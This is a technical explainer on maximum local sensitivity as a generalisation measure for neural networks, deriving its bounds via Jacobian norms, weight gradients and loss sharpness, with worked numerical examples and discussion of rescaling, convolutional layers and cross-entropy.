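# Maximum local sensitivity as a measure of neural network generalisation, and its relation to weight norms and per-layer bounds

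## What maximum local sensitivity measures and why it might predict generalisation

Maximum local sensitivity (MLS) measures how strongly a neural network's output reacts to small changes in its input. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, arranged in successive layers. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the desired outputs on a set of examples, the training set. To compute MLS, one finds the tiny change to each training example that moves the output most, divides the size of the output's movement by the size of the change, and averages these ratios over the training set. Researchers have proposed MLS and several related quantities as signs of whether a network will also do well on examples outside the training set.

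### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error (or loss, the penalty that training minimises) on new data and on its training data. Classical learning theory relates the gap to the richness of the whole family of functions a model could represent. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) recall in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* that, for networks of simple threshold units, one standard measure of richness equals the number of parameters, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the network.

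In practice, however, larger networks can generalise better. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 2,160 networks to perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, and the best generalisation came from a model with the maximum parameter count. A more direct argument against counting parameters is that the same architecture can fit both real and random labels. A two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. When the same architecture is trained on real labels and then separately on random ones, the generalisation gap is small in the first case and very large in the second, although the parameter count is identical. The difference must therefore come from the data and the particular function that training found.

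One way to measure a network's complexity is to look at how its function behaves near the data. Novak and colleagues compare $x^3 \sin x$ with $x$. The first looks more complicated, but for inputs between −0.01 and 0.01 it never exceeds about $10^{-8}$ and is practically constant. So a measure of complexity should probably take the inputs into account, which a parameter count cannot do.

### The Jacobian and its norms

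Let $f$ be a network with $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs. Its input-output Jacobian at a point $x$ is the $k \times d$ matrix $J(x)$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta .$$

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the linear approximation is exact until the perturbation crosses into another piece.

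The matrix $J$ maps the sphere of unit-length perturbations to an ellipsoid, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The spectral norm $\|J\|_2$ is the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, which is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, so it is at least as large as the spectral norm.

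Take a network with two inputs and two outputs whose Jacobian at some point is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A unit change in either input alone moves the output by a distance of 5. A unit change along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ moves it by $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$, the most of any direction, so this is the spectral norm. Changing one input at a time would therefore miss the largest change in the output. A unit change along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, moves the output by only $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{9+16+25} \approx 7.07$.

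The worst direction and a typical one differ little with two inputs but a lot with thousands. A random unit perturbation moves the output by $\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$ in the root-mean-square sense, while one in the worst direction moves it by $\sigma_1$, which is at least $\|J\|_F/\sqrt k$ when $k$ is smaller than $d$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, a perturbation in the worst direction therefore moves the output at least $\sqrt{307} \approx 17.5$ times as far as a random one. Sensitivity is similarly concentrated inside such a network. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that the Jacobian from the input to the penultimate layer typically has only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero.

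The Lipschitz constant $C$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in the domain. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, it equals the supremum of $\|J(x)\|_2$ over the whole domain, not just the data points. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, which is one reason people instead use quantities they can evaluate at the data.

### MLS and the quantities people confuse with it

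Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, define the MLS of a network on training samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as

$$\mathrm{MLS} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \|J(x_i)\|_2 .$$

The name invites a misreading. "Maximum" refers to the direction of the perturbation at each sample. Across samples the definition takes a plain average, so a handful of very sensitive training points can hide behind many calm ones. (Chen and colleagues also define a network-wide version, NMLS, which adds up the MLS values computed from the input of every linear layer to the final output.)

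Taking the largest value over the samples instead of the average gives the sample-maximum Jacobian norm, which Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Geometric complexity, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, introduced, is the average of the squared Frobenius norm $\|J(x_i)\|_F^2$. When all of them refer to the same outputs and the same samples, they obey

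$$\mathrm{MLS} \;\le\; \max_i \|J(x_i)\|_2 \;\le\; C, \qquad \mathrm{MLS}^2 \;\le\; \text{geometric complexity} \;\le\; \min(k,d)\, C^2 .$$

The chain on the left holds because an average cannot exceed a maximum, and a maximum over samples cannot exceed the supremum over the domain that contains them. The bound on MLS² uses the facts that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares and that the spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm. Dherin and colleagues derive the final inequality.

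If one training sample has the matrix $J$ above as its Jacobian and another has the identity matrix, the MLS is $(6.71+1)/2 \approx 3.85$ and the sample maximum is 6.71. The geometric complexity is $(50+2)/2 = 26$, and its square root, about 5.10, is below the sample maximum. With only the first sample, the square root is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, which is above the sample maximum. The square root of the geometric complexity can therefore be smaller or larger than the sample maximum.

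The literature is careless about these distinctions. Chen and colleagues build on 2021 work by Chao Ma and Lexing Ying, and note that Ma and Ying call the same kind of quantity "adversarial robustness" or the "Lipschitz constant". Khromov and Singh warn that the average spectral norm can be much smaller than the sample maximum and so cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant. Yet they also describe that average as "equivalent" to geometric complexity, which uses a different norm and squares it.

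Confusion also arises over what counts as the output. A classifier produces one score per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, stress that measuring sensitivity before or after the softmax makes a strong difference, because the softmax has a derivative close to zero when the network is very confident. They measure sensitivity by adding random noise to the input and recording how much the output scores vary, rather than by using a Jacobian.

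| Quantity | At one input | Across inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS (Chen and colleagues) | spectral norm | average, training samples | network output |
| Sample-maximum Jacobian norm (Khromov and Singh) | spectral norm | maximum, training samples | network output |
| Geometric complexity (Dherin and colleagues) | squared Frobenius norm | average, training samples | scores |
| "Jacobian norm" (Novak and colleagues) | Frobenius norm | average, test samples | probabilities |
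| Output sensitivity (Forouzesh and colleagues) | response to random noise | variance, test samples | scores |

Novak et al. and Forouzesh et al. both measure average-case sensitivity, so results about their quantities are evidence about maximum local sensitivity only by analogy.

### Why low sensitivity might help

The basic intuition is that a function which fits the training points and changes slowly between them cannot be far wrong near them. Suppose $f$ interpolates, meaning that it fits every training target exactly, and let $g$ be the true function that produced the targets. Take a new input $x$ at distance $r$ from a training point $x_i$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $C$ in that neighbourhood and $g$ has $C_g$, then on the way from $x_i$ to $x$ the two functions start out equal and drift apart by at most

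$$\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le (C + C_g)\, r .$$

Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, fitted a ReLU network with three layers of 300 units to ten points on a line. The network learned a function close to the shortest path through the points, although it could have represented a curve with thousands of linear pieces.

The argument can fail if the constant $C$ does not hold throughout the neighbourhood or the distance $r$ is not small. MLS does not guarantee the first condition, because it measures sensitivity only at the training points, and a network may be flat at all of them but steep in between. Dherin and colleagues similarly note that geometric complexity can be low while the Lipschitz constant is high. On the second condition, Chen and colleagues observe that the generalisation bound of Ma and Ying requires most test data to lie close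 to training data, which takes very extensive training coverage.

Low sensitivity should help a network generalise only if the true function is smooth too. Novak and colleagues regard this as a reasonable assumption for natural images but advise caution in tasks such as weather forecasting. Lower sensitivity is also not always better. A network with a Lipschitz constant near zero is nearly constant, which Khromov and Singh call essentially useless. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that has to find one fact in a long text. Its answer should stay the same if the text contains a typo but change when the question asks for a different fact. Low sensitivity in all directions would make the answer robust to typos but also less responsive to the question.

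### From double backpropagation to MLS

The idea is much older than the term "maximum local sensitivity". In 1992 Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed double backpropagation, which adds to the training loss a penalty on the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. Training with this penalty requires applying backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, to the result of an earlier backpropagation. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the loss is $J^\top$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, so it depends on the Jacobian $J$. It does not measure the size of $J$, however, because with a squared-error loss it is zero wherever the network fits a target exactly, no matter how large $J$ is there.

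Forouzesh and colleagues credit another early study, which had numerical results only on synthetic data, with first suggesting that sensitivity and generalisation are related. In 2011 Salah Rifai and colleagues penalised the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian in autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input. Sokolić and colleagues studied the Jacobian of the entire classifier and argued that a bounded spectral norm near the training samples is crucial for generalisation at any depth and width.

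Novak and colleagues (2018) compared thousands of networks and found that a network's Jacobian norm correlates with generalisation. Later work penalised the Jacobian directly, and *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) treats the Frobenius and spectral norms as the standard choices for this penalty.

The name MLS comes from a somewhat different line of work. Ma and Ying had shown that sharpness, a measure of how strongly the training loss curves as the weights change, puts an upper bound on the sensitivity of the output to the input. Chen and colleagues refined that bound and named the bounded quantity MLS. They introduced it as a measure of compression, meaning how close together a network's outputs are for nearby inputs, and they state that such robustness alone does not guarantee better generalisation.

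### How to compute it

For a classifier with few classes, computing the whole Jacobian $J$ directly is practical. Automatic differentiation, which training already uses, gives one row of $J$ per backward pass, so a CIFAR-10 network needs ten passes per image. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is then the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the $10 \times 10$ matrix $JJ^\top$.

Computing the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation for large networks. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, the Jacobian in Khromov and Singh's experiments has size $1{,}000 \times 150{,}528$ for each image. They estimate that evaluating all of these Jacobians for a single snapshot of the network takes almost as much computation as an entire training run, so they use subsets, for instance 200,000 images for the image classifier ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues average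 over 100 input samples in their experiments with a smaller network.

Power iteration avoids building the matrix. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe it for weight matrices, and it carries over to the Jacobian because automatic differentiation can compute the products $Jv$ and $J^\top u$ without ever writing $J$ down:

1. Start with a random unit vector $v$ in input space.
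2. Compute $u = Jv$ and rescale it to length one.
3. Compute $J^\top u$, rescale it to length one, and make it the new $v$.
4. Repeat from step 2. The length of $Jv$ is the current estimate of $\sigma_1$.

Each round shrinks the part of $v$ that lies outside the worst direction. For the matrix in the example, starting from $v = (1,0)$, the estimate is 5 at first, 6.672 after one round and 6.7078 after two. The exact value is 6.7082. Luo and colleagues give the error after $T$ rounds as of order $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$, so the method is slow when the two largest singular values are nearly equal. Stopping early can only understate the MLS, because the matrix cannot stretch any unit vector by more than $\sigma_1$.

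### The scale problem

Doubling the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer doubles its scores, their Jacobian and therefore the MLS. The predictions stay the same because the highest score is still the highest. Dividing the weights and biases by a thousand would likewise make the MLS a thousand times smaller without changing the accuracy. A terrible classifier can therefore have an arbitrarily low MLS, so the raw MLS alone cannot bound the classification error.

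The remedy is to compare sensitivity with the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Let the margin at a training point be $q$, and move away from the point by a distance $t$ in a direction $v$ of length one. To first order the scores change by $tJv$. The gap between the correct class and any rival then shrinks by at most $t\,\|Jv\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The prediction therefore holds at least as long as

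$$t < \frac{q}{\|Jv\|_1} .$$

This is the core of a theorem in *Neural Expansion*, which also subtracts from $q$ an allowance for the error of the linear approximation. Doubling all scores doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the distance does not change.

In the example, suppose the first output is the correct class and leads by a margin of 1. Along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the two scores rise by 2.12 and 6.36 per unit of distance, so the second catches up at a distance of 0.236. The formula guarantees the prediction only up to 0.118, half that distance, because it allows for the correct score falling while the other rises, whereas both rise in this direction.

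Scaling a network's outputs also scales its maximum local sensitivity (MLS), and how much this matters depends on the training loss. With squared error and fixed targets, the setting of Chen and colleagues' theory, a network that fits the training data exactly cannot rescale its outputs without losing the fit. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, pushing the loss towards zero requires ever larger scores, so MLS partly reflects how long the network was trained. Scaling up a confident classifier's scores increases the Jacobian of the scores but pushes the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities towards zero.

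MLS also depends on the scale of the inputs. Measuring them in units half as large halves the MLS. For this reason, Chen and colleagues compare raw MLS values only within one dataset. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, a family of image models, they found a correlation between MLS and sharpness only after normalising both.

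## Deriving the link from input gradients to weight gradients and sharpness

Sharpness limits sensitivity to the input because the first layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so a suitable small change to the matrix has the same effect on the later layers as a small change to the input. Ma and Ying (2021) derived their bound from this fact in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, and Chen and colleagues start from the same step.

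### The first-layer inequality

Write the network as $f(x) = h(Wx)$, where $W$ is the first weight matrix and $h$ stands for everything after the multiplication. Let $G(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the entries of $Wx$. Backpropagation computes $G$ on its way down to the first layer. By the chain rule, the input-output Jacobian is

$$J = G\,W .$$

The same matrix $G$ determines the gradient for the first-layer weights. Changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ changes $Wx$ by $\Delta W\,x$, so the derivative of output $a$ with respect to the weight $W_{bc}$ is $G_{ab}\,x_c$. Adding up the squares over all $a$, $b$ and $c$ gives

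$$\|\nabla_W f\|_F = \|G\|_F\,\|x\| .$$

Since $G$ appears in both formulas, we can eliminate it. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and a spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm, so

$$\|J\|_2 \;\le\; \|G\|_2\,\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \|G\|_F\,\|W\|_2 \;=\; \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F .$$

The factor $\|W\|_2/\|x\|$ bounds the size of the weight change needed to reproduce the effect of an input change. If the input moves by $\delta$, the weight change $\Delta W = W\delta\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$ has exactly the same effect, because $\Delta W\,x = W\delta$. Its Frobenius norm is $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$, which is at most $\|\delta\|\cdot\|W\|_2/\|x\|$. So if small changes in the weights barely change the output, small changes in the input cannot change it much either, provided that $\|W\|_2$ is not too large and $\|x\|$ is not too small.

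A small network will serve as the example from here on. It is $f(x) = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and two training inputs, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose targets equal the network's outputs, $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0)$. At $(1,1)$ both hidden units are active. There $G = V$, and the Jacobian is 1.5 times the identity matrix. At $(1,-1)$ the second unit is off, so $G$ and $J$ keep only their top-left entries, 0.5 and 1.5. The Jacobian therefore has spectral norm 1.5 at both inputs.

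But the weight gradients differ a lot. At $(1,1)$ the norm of $\nabla_W f$ is $\sqrt{9.25}\cdot\sqrt2 \approx 4.30$, and the inequality becomes $1.5 \le 9.12$. At $(1,-1)$ the norm is 0.71, and the inequality becomes $1.5 \le 1.5$.

### Sharpness at interpolation

The next step connects weight gradients to the curvature of the loss. Take the squared loss, averaged over $n$ samples with targets $y_i$:

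$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|f(x_i) - y_i\|^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ collects all the weights. Differentiating twice with respect to a single weight $\theta_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j^2} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left( \left\|\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}\right\|^2 + (f(x_i)-y_i)\cdot\frac{\partial^2 f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j^2} \right).$$

At interpolation $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every sample, and the second term disappears. Summing over all the weights gives the trace of the Hessian, which is the sharpness $S$:

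$$S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|_F^2 .$$

So sharpness is the mean squared weight gradient of the network's output. (Ma and Ying call this trace the "flatness" of the minimum, which is confusing because a larger value means a sharper one.)

Real training stops slightly short of interpolation. Chen and colleagues show that if every output lies within $\varepsilon$ of its target and the second derivatives of the outputs stay below a constant $M$, the error in the identity is at most $\varepsilon M$ times the number of weights. This bound is weak for networks with millions of weights. In plain fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks, however, the output is a piecewise linear function of any single weight when the others are fixed, so $\partial^2 f/\partial\theta_j^2$ is zero except at a kink. The identity then holds at almost any weights, whether or not the network fits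 its targets. Interpolation still matters for smooth activations and for the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which involve two different weights.

In the example, the first layer contributes $4.30^2 = 18.5$ at the input $(1,1)$. The hidden activations there are $(3, 0.5)$, with squared norm 9.25. Each of the two outputs has its own row of $V$, so $V$ contributes $2 \times 9.25 = 18.5$, and the total is 37. At $(1,-1)$ the contributions are 0.5 and 18, which total 18.5. The sharpness is the average of the two totals, 27.75.

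### From MLS to sharpness in three steps

Chen and colleagues combine the two results into a chain $A \le B \le C \le D$, where $C$ has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant:

$$A = \frac1n\sum_i \|J(x_i)\|_2 = \mathrm{MLS}, \qquad B = \frac{\|W\|_2}{n}\sum_i \frac{\|\nabla_W f(x_i)\|_F}{\|x_i\|},$$

$$C = \|W\|_2\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_W f(x_i)\|_F^2}, \qquad D = \|W\|_2\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{S} .$$

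In the example $A = 1.5$, $B \approx 5.3$, $C \approx 6.5$ and $D \approx 11.2$.

The step from A to B is the first-layer inequality, averaged over the samples. It is an equality only if, at every sample, $W$ maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction to which $G$ reacts most, and $G$ has a single nonzero singular value, so that its spectral and Frobenius norms agree. In the example, the input $(1,-1)$ satisfies both conditions, but $(1,1)$ fails the first. There $W$ stretches the first coordinate most, by a factor of 3, while the later layer reacts most to the second, also by a factor of 3. No direction is scaled by both factors, so the true sensitivity is 1.5, while the product of the spectral norms is 9. Using the Frobenius norm of $G$ instead raises the bound only slightly, to 9.12.

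The same chain applies beyond the worst direction. The Frobenius norm of $J = GW$ is also at most $\|G\|_F\|W\|_2$, so $B$ limits the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian just as it limits MLS. Dherin and colleagues use the same kind of transfer to argue that pressure towards small weight gradients during training also favours low geometric complexity.

**From B to C.** Chen and colleagues apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the factors' root-mean-squares. Equality requires the two factors, $1/\|x_i\|$ and $\|\nabla_W f(x_i)\|_F$, to be proportional across samples, so the weight-gradient norm multiplied by the input length must be the same for every sample. Chen and colleagues state the condition as a constant ratio of weight-gradient norm to input length, which is enough only if all the inputs also have the same length. The inputs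 in the example do have the same length, so the gap between 5.3 and 6.5 comes entirely from the uneven weight-gradient norms, 4.30 and 0.71.

The last step, from C to D, replaces the gradient for the first layer with the gradient for all the weights. This step is exact only if the outputs do not depend on the other weights, as in a linear model, which has just one layer. In the example, the second layer contributes 18.25 of the total sharpness of 27.75. Deeper networks have more layers that contribute, and in the trained network that Chen and colleagues checked, this step had the largest gap.

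Ma and Ying's original version was looser. They treated networks with a single output and multiplied by $1/\min_i\|x_i\|$ where Chen and colleagues have the root-mean-square of $1/\|x_i\|$. The difference can be large. Suppose 999 inputs have length 1 and one nearly black image has length 0.01. Ma and Ying's factor is then 100, and Chen and colleagues' is about 3.3. (In fairness, Ma and Ying's bound also covers a slightly larger quantity, the root-mean-square of the input gradients and not their average.)

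### Rescaling the layers

If we halve $W$ and double $V$, the network computes the same function, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. $A$ is therefore still 1.5. $B$ and $C$ do not change either, because the first layer's weight gradient doubles ($G$ contains $V$) while $\|W\|_2$ halves, and the two effects cancel. Sharpness rises to about 42.6, with the first layer now contributing 38 and the second about 4.6. Yet $D$ falls to about 6.9, because $\|W\|_2$ shrinks by a larger factor than $\sqrt S$ grows.

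Sharpness and the bound that contains it can therefore move in opposite directions while the function stays the same. As $W$ shrinks and $V$ grows, sharpness increases without limit, while $D$ falls towards $C$, which is 6.5 here. A flat minimum guarantees low sensitivity only if the first-layer weights are also small.

Ma and Ying acknowledge that, with ReLU, one can make the first layer arbitrarily large and the second correspondingly small. They argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on small random batches, does not find such solutions. With very small steps, training conserves the difference between the squared Frobenius norms of adjacent layers. In the example, rescaling changes the squared norms from 9.25 each to about 2.3 and 37, so such training could not lead from one network to the other. Ma and Ying also measured the spectral norm of the first layer of a fully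 connected network during training on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. It rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and had reached only 2.27 after 50,000.

That is reassuring for a single run whose first layer has settled. It is less helpful for comparing networks, whose layers may have settled at different sizes. Chen and colleagues found groups of trained networks in which MLS and $D$ were negatively correlated, although MLS and sharpness were positively correlated. They attribute this to the factor in front of $\sqrt S$.

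### Adding up all the layers

The network from any linear layer onwards is itself a network, whose input is the activity that arrives at that layer. The first-layer argument therefore applies to every linear layer in turn. Let $x_i^l$ be the input to layer $l$ for sample $i$, with weight matrix $W_l$, and let $\mathrm{MLS}_l$ be the MLS from that point to the final output. Stopping at the $C$ stage of the chain, each layer obeys

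$$\mathrm{MLS}_l \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\|W_l\|_2^2}{\|x_i^l\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_{W_l} f(x_i)\|_F^2} .$$

NMLS is the sum of the left-hand sides. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more, this time across the layers, gives

$$\mathrm{NMLS} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_2^2}{\|x_i^l\|^2}}\;\sqrt{S} .$$

The gradients for all the weight matrices are now useful because they add up to the sharpness, apart from the contribution of any biases. The earlier step from $C$ to $D$ included the later layers in the bound without any benefit.

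In the example, the MLS from the input is 1.5. From the hidden layer onwards, the network is just $V$, which has spectral norm 3, so the NMLS is 4.5. The bound is about $2.34 \times \sqrt{27.75} \approx 12.3$.

A drawback of NMLS, not obvious from its definition, is that it depends on how the network divides the function among its layers. MLS depends only on the function, so layer rescaling does not change it. Halving $W$ and doubling $V$ raises NMLS from 4.5 to 7.5 and raises the bound to 26.8. Doubling $W$ and halving $V$ instead lowers NMLS to 3.0 but raises the bound to 36.9. Chen and colleagues found that NMLS and its bound rose and fell together in all their experiments, but the inequality does not guarantee this.

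### Residual and convolutional layers

Many modern networks contain residual layers, which add their input to their output. Suppose the first layer turns $x$ into $x + \phi(Wx)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function, and let $J_{\text{next}}$ be the Jacobian from the input of the next layer to the final output. The input now reaches the next layer by two routes, and the chain rule gives

$$J = J_{\text{next}} + J_{\text{next}}\,K\,W ,$$

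where $K$ holds the slopes of the activation. The gradient for $W$ has norm $\|J_{\text{next}}K\|_F\,\|x\|$, as before, so the second route obeys the old inequality and the first simply stays:

$$\|J\|_2 - \|J_{\text{next}}\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F .$$

Each residual layer can thus add only a limited amount to the sensitivity. If one writes this down for every residual layer and adds up the inequalities, the intermediate Jacobians cancel. If the last layer is linear with weights $W_L$, what remains is

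$$\|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \|W_L\|_2 + \sum_{l<L}\frac{\|W_l\|_2}{\|x^l\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_l} f(x)\|_F .$$

Averaging over the samples and applying Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum by a multiple of $\sqrt S$, as with NMLS. The term $\|W_L\|_2$ remains however flat the minimum is. If all the earlier weights are zero, the network is $W_L x$, and its MLS is exactly $\|W_L\|_2$.

Chen and colleagues include convolutional layers because these layers are linear, but linearity is not enough to guarantee the formula $\|\nabla_W f\|_F = \|G\|_F\|x\|$. The formula also assumes that every entry of $W$ is a separate weight. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, the kernel, across the image, so many entries of $W$ share a weight and their gradients can cancel.

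Suppose four pixels in a ring all have the value 1, and the kernel $(1,-1)$ subtracts each pixel's neighbour from it. The output sums the four differences with weights $1, -1, 1, -1$. All the differences are zero, so the output is zero and does not change to first order with any of the weights. With a target of zero, the sharpness is zero. Yet the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel is 2 or −2, so the spectral norm of the Jacobian is 4, whereas the chain would require it to be at most 0. If sharpness is defined over the weights that training adjusts, the bound is therefore a theorem for fully connected layers but not for convolutions in general. Sharpness and MLS moved together in the convolutional networks that Chen and colleagues trained, but this is an observation and does not follow from the derivation.

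### Sharpness measures that ignore rescaling

A natural response to the rescaling problem is to build the size of the weights into the measure of sharpness. Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues did so in 2019 with matrix-normalised sharpness,

$$S_{\text{matrix}} = \sum_l \|W_l\|_2\,\sqrt{S_l} ,$$

where $S_l$ is the part of the Hessian's trace that belongs to the weights of layer $l$. Layer rescaling multiplies $\|W_l\|_2$ by some factor and divides $\sqrt{S_l}$ by the same factor, so the sum stays the same.

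Chen and colleagues show that this quantity comes straight out of their derivation. In the bound for $\mathrm{MLS}_l$ above, move the input lengths to the left-hand side and add up the layers:

$$\sum_l \bar x^l\,\mathrm{MLS}_l \;\le\; S_{\text{matrix}}, \qquad \bar x^l = \left(\frac1n\sum_i\frac{1}{\|x_i^l\|^2}\right)^{-1/2} .$$

Here $\bar x^l$ is a kind of average length of the inputs to layer $l$. The left-hand side is a version of NMLS that weights each layer by the size of its inputs, and it does not change under rescaling either. In the example it is 11.18, compared with 22.1 for $S_{\text{matrix}}$.

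Elementwise-adaptive sharpness, from Jungmin Kwon and colleagues, goes further and takes each weight separately. It measures the average rise in the loss when every weight receives random noise in proportion to its own size. For tiny noise and squared loss at interpolation, it equals

$$S_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_j \theta_j^2\left\|\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}\right\|^2 .$$

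To connect this with the input, keep only the first-layer terms, which are $G_{ab}^2W_{bc}^2x_c^2$. The Jacobian entry $J_{ac}$ is the sum of $G_{ab}W_{bc}$ over the $m$ units of the first layer, and the square of a sum of $m$ terms is at most $m$ times the sum of their squares. Hence

$$S_{\text{adaptive}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{a,c} J_{ac}(x_i)^2\,x_{i,c}^2 .$$

Chen and colleagues call the double average on the right, without the factor $1/m$, the input-invariant MLS. It measures the response to relative changes in each input number, so it does not depend on the units of the inputs. In the example it is 3.375, and with $m = 2$ the inequality becomes $6.75 \ge 1.69$.

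This quantity is the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after each column is multiplied by the matching input value. Its name is somewhat misleading, since it involves no spectral norm or worst-case direction. The factor $1/m$ makes the guarantee weak for a wide first layer.

Chen and colleagues found the input-invariant MLS too computationally demanding to calculate for their 181 pretrained vision transformers, so they used the average of $\|x_i\|^2\,\|J(x_i)\|_2^2$ instead. That average is never smaller than the input-invariant MLS; in the example it is 4.5. An upper bound on the input-invariant MLS therefore does not bound the average, so the theorem does not cover the correlation they reported for these models.

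The following table shows how the example's quantities respond to rescaling.

| Quantity | Original | $W$ halved, $V$ doubled | $W$ doubled, $V$ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS ($A$) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $C$ | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| $D$ | 11.2 | 6.9 | 36.8 |
| Sharpness | 27.75 | 42.6 | 75.4 |
| NMLS | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| NMLS bound | 12.3 | 26.8 | 36.9 |
| Matrix-normalised sharpness | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
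| Elementwise-adaptive sharpness | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

### Why cross-entropy breaks the sharpness identity

For a general loss $\ell$ on the outputs, the second derivative with respect to a weight becomes

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j^2} = \frac1n\sum_i\left( \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}^{\!\top} H_\ell\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j} + \nabla\ell\cdot\frac{\partial^2 f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j^2}\right),$$

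where $\nabla\ell$ and $H_\ell$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. With squared error $H_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so the first term is simply the squared weight gradient. With cross-entropy $H_\ell$ depends on the predicted probabilities, and it shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain. So does $\nabla\ell$, if the certain predictions are correct. Curvature can therefore vanish while the weight gradients of the scores stay large or even grow.

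A closed formula makes this concrete. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, work with the exact Hessian trace for a network with one hidden layer that sorts inputs into two classes. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of class 1, $q_i$ the true label (0 or 1), $r_i$ the hidden activations, $v_b$ the output weights, and $\phi'$ and $\phi''$ the first and second derivatives of the activation function at each hidden unit $b$. Summed over the samples, the trace is

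$$\sum_i\Big[\,p_i(1-p_i)\big(1+\|r_i\|^2\big) + \big(1+\|x_i\|^2\big)\Big(p_i(1-p_i)\sum_b v_b^2\,\phi_{ib}'^2 + (p_i-q_i)\sum_b v_b\,\phi_{ib}''\Big)\Big].$$

Every term carries a factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ or $p_i - q_i$, and both go to zero for confident, correct predictions.

Suppose a ReLU network of this type gives the correct class 1 a probability of 99%. Doubling the output weights and the output bias doubles the score and raises the probability to about 99.99%. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls 97-fold, from 0.0099 to about 0.0001, while the squared weight gradients for the first layer grow only fourfold. The sample's contribution to the trace therefore falls by a factor of at least 24, although the scores are now twice as sensitive to the input.

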